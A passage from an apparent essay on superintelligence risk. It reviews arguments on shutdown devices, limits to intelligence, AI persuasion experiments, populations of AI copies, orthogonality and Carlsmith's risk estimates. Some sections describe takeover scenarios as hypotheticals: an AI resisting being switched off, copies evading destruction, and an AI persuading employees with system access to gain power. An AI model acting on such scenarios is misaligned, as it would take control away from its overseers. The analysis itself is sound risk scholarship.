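The stories differ mainly in what the traveller brings. Franklin's crew found in the Arctic that even plenty of equipment may not help if it is the wrong kind. An AI would have two advantages over Davis's genius. It would arrive in a world already full of computers, factories and people who carry out instructions sent by email. It might also have copies running elsewhere, so destroying one might not stop it, whereas the villagers can stop the genius with a single killing.

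Davis thinks people can simply keep the ability to turn a machine off. His review proposes putting a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal or even sets off a small grenade. This might work well for a robot in a known place. In the interview he makes two exceptions: machines that malicious people design to resist shutdown, and machines that would cause too much harm if turned off, such as one that runs the power grid. The second exception could come to cover a lot of AI if people hand over more of the work they depend on. Davis put the chance that autonomous AI will be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. His doubts about how much power intelligence brings are only part of the reason for this estimate. He also thought it would be fairly easy to give machines adequate moral rules.

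### Where more intelligence stops helping

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, borrowing a term from economics, and illustrates the idea with an air force that has too few planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

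The speed of the outside world limits how much power more intelligence brings. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last. Missing data is another limit. Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. Physical laws set limits too, for example on how densely engineers can pack transistors.

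Some systems are also chaotic, which means that small errors in measurement grow until a forecast is useless. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 10 days, and measuring them a million times more accurately extends it by only about 20.

Amodei's remaining limit is other people. Laws, clinical trials and public reluctance all slow down technologies that work. He notes that an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, would not want to break laws or hurt people to get around these constraints, but that an unaligned AI would raise the question of risk again. This limit is therefore weakest for unaligned AI, the case that matters most for estimates of danger. The other limits may also restrict harmful uses less than beneficial ones. Researchers who want to cure a disease have to learn how to fix a body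 without damaging it and then prove that they can, while someone who wants to disable a hospital's computers has much less to learn.

Amodei thinks the limits on what intelligence can achieve may loosen over time. Intelligence might help build a bigger particle accelerator, or invent a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. He expects AI to face heavy bottlenecks at first and then increasingly find ways around them, though never around the laws of physics.

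He also argues that a lack of insight holds biology back more than people think. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. CRISPR, now used to edit genes, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. This inference is reasonable for ideas that were available and went unnoticed. But missed ideas are easy to spot afterwards, and he doesn't count the discoveries that had to wait for an instrument or a long series of experiments.

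### Power that comes from tools and access

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski collected many short objections in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, wants to put his cat in a carrier. He may understand the cat very well, but his intelligence won't get it into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. In another, Intel's best chip designers are stranded on a desert island, and they need centuries to make microchips again.

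Both examples show that intelligence needs some means of acting, but each removes the means that the person would normally have. Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, and he lived a full and influential life with that kind of help. The chip designers need suppliers, factories and other specialists. Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered Go without human records, would not solve their problem on the island, because they mostly lack equipment. An AI with an internet connection, a budget and people willing to work for it would be more like Hawking with his assistants than like the designers on the island.

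In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that risk depends on power rather than intelligence. People today have much the same bodies and brains as people before modern technology, but modern knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that modern humans are, in a sense, already superintelligent compared with their ancestors. They see AI as one more tool that people will use to increase their own abilities.

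Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster. AI systems acquire power by becoming more capable, and then people lose control of them. People who fear superintelligence usually consider the first step nearly impossible to prevent, and hope to give AI good aims so that its power does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, through measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also expect companies and governments to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly.

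Their argument changes the comparison in premise 5. An AI would face people equipped with their own AI, rather than the unaided humans of Yudkowsky's savanna. This weakens the analogy with chimpanzees, who had no share in human technology. But the argument depends on people's AI remaining a tool. If that AI makes most of the plans and carries them out, and its owner can no longer check them, it is doubtful whether the owner has gained the power.

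In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people were already adopting AI quickly, even in serious work such as medicine, so slow adoption was not a reliable safeguard. The disagreement is partly about how people will behave, which no measurement of a machine's intelligence would settle.

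Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance and human stubbornness limit how well anyone can do at these tasks.

### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is a good test of the "book learning" picture of AI, which Yudkowsky criticised in 2008 for leaving out social skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

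In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. In the first experiment, the typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparison with that group.

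The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public and the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and about half had held 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

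| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament competitors | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

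Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could also see how much each of their past conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. After about eight hours, they did slightly better, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

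The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per message and begun almost at once, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken 95 seconds over each message. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

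Saving time brought power in this case. Davis's slow machine could have made the same 37 claims if the listener had been willing to wait, but people do not stay in a conversation for hours to hear out a slower speaker. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The result is also weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's picture than it appears from the headline numbers. He imagined a machine that understood people far better than other people do. The AI in these experiments beat champion debaters at changing minds mostly by supplying a lot of information very quickly, which is close to book learning.

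In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain, but the AI clearly had the larger effect. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from acting against one's own interests, so the experiment doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

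Most of the effect on opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger by text. Experienced negotiators, politicians or a participant's own friends might be more persuasive than the debaters.

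### Getting people to listen

Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to find somebody who will listen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a political campaign would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On that estimate, a machine that beats world champions would cut a campaign's cost per persuaded voter by about a quarter to a half, which is useful but not overwhelming.

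Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of those it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of these stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. That result is weak evidence about how well chatbots persuade, because advertisements are not conversations and many other things affect elections.

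Tadepalli concludes that persuasiveness in studies has not translated into influence in the world. This seems right so far for mass politics. But an AI that wanted power might not need to persuade the public. It could try to persuade a few employees with access to important systems, who already talk to it all day and have reason to trust it, so it would already have their attention. Neither the experiments nor the election tested this kind of persuasion, and the low reply rates of strangers offer little reassurance about it.

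### Whether intelligence endangers those who have it

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that general intelligence gives humans extraordinary power to achieve their ends, but questions whether it helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as the 300,000 years he gives for *Homo sapiens*. Traits such as small bodies and flexible diets, rather than large brains, helped animals survive mass extinctions. Humans have developed nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pandemics. Klotz suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence.

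Several of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Horseshoe crabs and sharks are whole groups of species, many of which have died out, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. No animal with human-level intelligence existed during any of the five great mass extinctions, so they don't show whether such intelligence helps a species survive. Klotz acknowledges that a more intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but replies that none has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction. Traits other than intelligence can also make a planet dangerous. Cyanobacteria, which he praises for lasting billions of years, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many organisms then alive.

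Klotz's argument about power is better than his argument about survival. People can use the same understanding of biology to cure a disease or to create one, and they may learn to do dangerous things before they learn to prevent them. Klotz infers that even an AI with good aims would be dangerous, since it too could change the world in ways it did not fully foresee. His argument requires only that the power of a machine, or of people using one, grow faster than their foresight, whereas Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe requires a machine with the wrong goals. Klotz doesn't show that this must happen, and an AI might improve foresight as much as it improves everything else. But if he is right about the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor's more reassuring picture, in which people keep control of AI and grow more powerful by using it, also carries an existential risk.

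## Conceptions of superintelligence and the risks each implies

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the superior intellect is one mind or many, and whether it has aims of its own. The risks depend on these details. A brilliant machine with the wrong goals might resist attempts to switch it off. A program that only designs microbes has no goals of its own, but a terrorist could use it to start a pandemic.

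### One mind that is faster or better

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests a single machine as far above people as people are above apes. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three ways a system might surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter, summarises a speed superintelligence as one that could do what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its makers can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Pablo and Leo's wiki entry *Quality superintelligence* adds to the definition that such a system is at least as fast as a typical human mind.

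The chimpanzee comparison is mainly an argument about the quality of intelligence rather than its speed, because a chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not prove a theorem. A speed superintelligence would be more like a person who thinks so fast that the rest of the world seems almost to have stopped.

Either a speed superintelligence or a quality superintelligence could escape human control. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast as its supervisor does 800 hours of work, or 20 working weeks, while she sleeps for eight hours. She might find out too late what it has done, even if she can understand every step. With a quality superintelligence, she might be unable to tell whether a plan was safe however long she studied it, so she would have to judge it by its results or rely on another machine's assessment.

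Bostrom thinks human achievements are due more to the design of individual brains than to membership of a giant collective, and he cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands. But small bands also depend on what earlier generations learned. The Polar Inuit lived in such a band, and when an epidemic killed their elders, they couldn't reinvent the kayak.

### Many copies that learn from each other

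Dario Amodei calls the millions of fast AI copies he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2025 essay on fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people overlook the collective advantages of AI workers. A company can't clone its best engineer, but it could copy an AI that had learned the job, and the copies could share what they learned.

The objection that one clever machine would lack the culture that makes humanity powerful is much weaker against a population of AIs than against a lone genius. A population trained on human writing would start with much of what people have already learned and could add to it, as a society does.

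This advantage could be large under Henrich's model of cultural evolution, in which α measures how much skill the typical learner loses in copying. Software copies exactly, so α would be zero and skill would grow in a population of any size. Machines that kept backups also could not lose skills as the Polar Inuit did.

But if every copy is identical and does the same thing, β, the variation between learners, is also close to zero and nothing improves. To improve, the copies would have to try different things and report what they found. Even then, with α at zero and the same β for both groups, 30,000 agents would improve only about 3.9 times as fast per generation as nine agents, though the model leaves out the gains from dividing up a large job.

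AI companies already run many agents at once. Anthropic gave a figure of about 30,000 in September 2026, though this doesn't show how many were working together. OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

A smaller experiment gives some idea of what shared learning can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its model Claude worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings in a shared forum. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

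The agents therefore worked far more hours than the people, who would have worked about 80 hours between them in a normal working week. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the extra hours. But extra hours are a real advantage of a population that anyone can enlarge for about $22 per agent-hour. Nine agents can work 800 hours in less than four days.

An AI's power would then depend on how much hardware it could get. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that an AI that makes a running copy of itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the computers they run on. A company with a fixed set of chips can run only about a tenth as many agents if it runs each one ten times as fast. A single genius-level AI might hide on one machine, but a country of them would need data centres, which governments can find and regulate.

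Coordination also takes time and effort. If each of 30,000 agents posted 200 words a day to a common forum, an agent would have to read six million words a day to keep up with all of it. The population would need editors, departments or some other way of deciding who should know what. Human review can also slow the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

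The same article describes a future in which people still direct AI and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic warns that this could bring authoritarian surveillance and manipulation tailored to each target. In this future, a few people could gain enormous power even if their AIs did exactly as they were told. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and police, who could refuse orders or leak information, but a ruler with enough obedient AIs would need far fewer of them.

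Copies can also share a flaw. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous error in a plan. All ten will miss it about once in ten billion times if their mistakes are unrelated, but they could all miss it one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. If the flaw is in the copies' goals, the whole population might pursue the same wrong goals, and so act much like the single genius.

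### Services and savants

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do almost anything people wanted, without any single agent that had long-term goals of its own.

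With Drexler's services, the more likely dangers are misuse, since someone could order a weapon instead of a medicine, and accidents when people connect services they don't fully understand. The main limit is that somebody has to choose the tasks and combine the results. This is also a weakness of the proposal, because a firm that lets one system choose the tasks will usually work faster. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, expect powerful AIs to pursue goals stubbornly because doing so is useful for a wide range of tasks. Drexler's services are probably best seen as an option for developers, and the growing use of agents suggests that many developers will choose otherwise.

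John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that narrow programs are a more urgent threat than any general one. He defines a savant as a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are both savants.

Sotos distinguishes the "central system" that does the thinking from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. A mind without peripheral systems cannot hurt anyone. Joseph Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos remarks that the same brain could not have caused these deaths in Switzerland.

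Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people with savant software could make such a plague sooner. He also argues that savant software for biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence by definition excels at biotechnology too. That doesn't follow, because one general system could become good at biotechnology and everything else at about the same time.

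He supports his ranking with a calculation. Suppose that *N* people know how to end civilisation, and that each independently has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median remaining lifetime in years is then

ln 0.5 ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding one more biologist shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding one more shortens it by less than seven hours. A superintelligence only as dangerous as one of these biologists would therefore add very little risk.

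The result depends almost entirely on that last assumption. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to another 50,000 biologists. His formula implies that adding this machine to the first example would cut the median from 231 years to about 13 and raise the chance of collapse within 20 years from about 6% to about 66%. He argues that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a more likely and more immediate prospect than a murderous machine. But even in a world that already had those 50,000 people, the machine would halve the median, from about 14 years to about seven.

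Measuring risk in years of life lost also partly explains why the losses in his original examples are tiny. One more biologist adds the same one-in-a-million annual risk to either world, but the more dangerous world loses less time because it had less time left.

His practical advice is better than his ranking. Controls on laboratories, weapons and essential networks would help against malicious people now and might help against a superintelligence later. Even a brilliant plan could require billions of doses of an engineered virus, and people might notice during the time it took to make them. Controls would remove the easy means of attack, though a superintelligence could invent others that nobody had thought to guard against.

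### AI as part of a society

In 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that people should regard large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies let people use what others have learned. On this view, asking whether a language model is cleverer than a person is a little like asking whether a library is. The model's advantage comes from the human knowledge in it, and it depends on people to keep producing more.

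This is quite a good description of a chatbot that summarises what people have written. It is a worse description of agents that spend 800 hours proposing and testing hypotheses, because their results were not in any library. It is also less reassuring than it might seem, because a technology can concentrate power or spread the same error to millions of users without having any goals. Stalin's security apparatus was a bureaucracy, and markets can ruin people without anyone intending it.

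Evans took a related view in 2026 with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, treating advanced intelligence as social and plural. People and many different AI systems would solve problems together, and none of them would be a superintelligence alone. Ten different reviewers are less likely to share a blind spot than ten copies of one reviewer. But different systems can also work against each other, or cause harm for which nobody is responsible. If this picture is right, safety depends as much on the rules and institutions that connect the systems as on the goals of each system.

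### Whether a higher kind of mind is possible

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, accepts that people could build AGI but denies that it could surpass humans as far as humans surpass insects. He reasons that thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can increase.

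The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that if the problem is speed or memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He calls people universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that has an explanation.

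In the interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asks whether this is true of everyone. He says more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, meaning they could not total a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that, except in cases such as brain damage, people differ in their "software", which includes what they know, what they care about and the culture they grew up in. Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that adults may treat children who look alike in similar ways, and that some unknown part of this treatment may affect IQ. That is possible, but hard to test because he does not say which part.

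Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned the symbol manipulations from which all computation is built, but would have had no idea why he was doing them. Speed also matters, because being able to follow a machine's reasoning in principle is not much help if it takes a lifetime. A person doing one simple operation per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to do a billion of them.

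Deutsch also told Patel that he thinks an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind if someone could make intricate enough changes to its neurons. This weakens his case against higher minds. If the same hardware can run either an ape's program or a person's, then universal hardware doesn't explain the difference between them, and it doesn't rule out a program better than the human one. He has to rely on his claim about explanations, which is much less secure than the theory of computation.

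Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He would raise them as members of an open society with full rights, and he expects some of them to rebel if people enslave them. He isn't worried that they would run on better hardware, because the same technology would speed up human thought. But if the machines get faster years before people do, they will have an advantage for those years. Even without that speed, they can copy themselves, which people can't.

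Deutsch doesn't regard present AI as a step towards AGI. One point in the summary of a talk in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* is that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch wrote that every gain in AI's abilities had come from narrowing the range of things a program considers, as chess engines do by ignoring most moves. Language models no longer fit this description, because they have become broader as they have improved.

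The different conceptions imply different dangers:

| Conception | Advantage over people | Main danger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single genius (quality) | Work that people cannot do or check | Loss of control | Access to tools, equipment and data |
| Speed | Acts before people can respond | Loss of control | The pace of experiments and other people |
| Population of copies (collective) | Numbers and shared learning | Concentration of power, or a flaw in every copy | Hardware and coordination |
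| Savants | Superhuman skill in a few domains | Misuse | Access to laboratories, weapons and networks |
| AI services | Almost any ability on request | Misuse and accidents | People have to choose and combine tasks |
| Cultural technology | Easy use of what others know | Concentration of power and shared errors | New knowledge has to come from people |
| Social and plural intelligence | A variety of minds working together | Accidents and conflicts for which nobody is responsible | The quality of institutions |
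| Universal explainers | None in kind, though perhaps in speed and memory | Crime and rebellion, as with people | Hardware, and upgrades to human thought |

### Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Deutsch also believes that forcing a mind to serve a single aim makes it worse at solving unexpected problems. He blames this for hundreds of thousands of years of near-stasis in prehistory, when he thinks adults trained children never to depart from tradition. The essay gives little direct evidence for this history. If he is right about minds, though, a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would be a poor strategist, and this well-known example of AI catastrophe would fail.

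Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a related problem. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk in three steps:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

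They call the first premise the singularity claim, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. An argument that combines the two premises is invalid if the word changes meaning between them.

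Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to wonder whether it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence with all human abilities and more could not do the same. If it could, the orthogonality thesis would be doubtful.

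If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the singularity claim is the doubtful one. AlphaGo is superhuman at reaching its goal, but it is not dangerous because it considers only moves in Go. To become dangerous, it would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could look beyond its immediate task as the general does would seem to have general intelligence, and could then consider whether winning at Go was important.

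Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". According to the standard argument, this system could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

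In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He thinks nearly every aspect of intelligence would serve some goal. Understanding an off switch helps an AI win at Go, and understanding ethics might help it predict what people will do. A superintelligence would therefore be able to reason about ethics at least as well as people can, but what it did with its conclusions would depend on its goals.

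Suppose an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It will judge by its current goal, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, and that will usually be to keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI changed its goal, and promise a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first AI would then adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

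He also says the complaint about which thoughts are possible is ambiguous, because an AI can consider a statement without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The statement that killing everyone is bad, even if it makes no difference to the number of games won, is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and a superintelligent Go player will reject it. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the AI may accept that the statement is true and not care.

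Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The Tall Order holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out.

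Even a perfectly moral AI might not be safe for people. Bostrom considered the possibility that pleasure is the only thing of objective value. A superintelligence that acted on this view would have moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström treats the Tall Order as a reason to lower the estimate of risk, though not to zero. Suppose the risk is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If there is a 30% chance that it is true, the overall risk is 14%.

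His reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine that understands the world broadly enough to be dangerous can also understand ethics without being motivated by it, so the two premises can use the same sense of "intelligence". But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show how likely such a machine is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible from the much stronger claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any goal. The first claim is enough to show that there is some risk, but the size of the risk depends on which goals developers are likely to give their machines, on purpose or by accident.

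Häggström thinks people revise their goals because they are confused about what they ultimately want. His paperclip maximiser has no such confusion. A machine that learned from human writing might acquire much of this confusion, which would make it harder to predict than either the paperclip maximiser or the morally reflective superintelligence that Müller and Cannon have in mind.

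## How far these conceptions explain differences in risk forecasts

Premise 5 is partly a claim about forecasters. If it is right, people who picture superintelligence as a slightly better Einstein should give lower risk estimates than people who picture something as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Changing someone's picture should also change their estimate.

Many people call their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI their "P(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Paul Christiano and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). These guesses may be about different events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability.

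### How a picture of AI enters an estimate

One simple way to estimate the risk is to multiply three probabilities: that people build very advanced AI, that its advantage over humanity is decisive, and that it has harmful goals and nobody manages to contain it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two forecasters agree on 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the third.

The first forecaster imagines a single genius far beyond human understanding and puts the middle probability at 0.9. Her estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 14.4%. The second imagines a collection of services that people direct and puts the middle probability at 0.05, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 18, although they agree about whether the AI will arrive and how hard it is to make safe.

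In practice, a different conception of intelligence would probably change more than one of the probabilities. Drexler's services have no long-term goals of their own, so the second forecaster might also lower the last probability to 0.02. His estimate would then be 0.08%.

But the calculation covers only loss of control. If both forecasters also see a separate 3% chance of catastrophe through misuse, their totals are about 17% and 3.8%, and the first is only 4.5 times the second. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool can therefore think loss of control is very unlikely and still consider AI quite dangerous.

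### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more detailed estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He gave each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

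| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
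| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is the closest to the middle term in the simpler calculation. Raising its probability from 40% to 90% would raise the result from about 5% to 11.6%, and lowering it to 5% would reduce the result to 0.6%. How a forecaster conceives of AI also affects how likely they find the second premise. Carlsmith's doubts about that premise are mainly that many tasks may not need systems that plan and understand power, perhaps because collections of specialised programs can do them.

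Carlsmith rarely uses the word "intelligence", and when he does, he means a loose group of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He finds the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Like Davis, he points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never gained control over them. He also notes that people will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. His argument requires AI systems to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, not to exceed us as we exceed chimpanzees. A forecaster can therefore reach a worrying estimate of risk without the species-level argument.

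Multiplying many probabilities can mislead. Someone who never goes above 90% for any premise can reach at most 73% with three premises and 53% with six. Carlsmith adds that people may fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier premises had come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

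He also gave a version with three premises: that people can build such systems (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and that the unsafe ones disempower humanity (20%). The product is again about 5%. A reviewer who used nearly the same three premises put them at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%.

The largest disagreement is over the last step, where the reviewer's probability is almost five times Carlsmith's. This step combines how powerful the AI would be with how well people would respond, and the reviewer expected civilisation to respond incompetently, so even a comparison this detailed doesn't isolate a belief about intelligence.

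### What experts told the surveys

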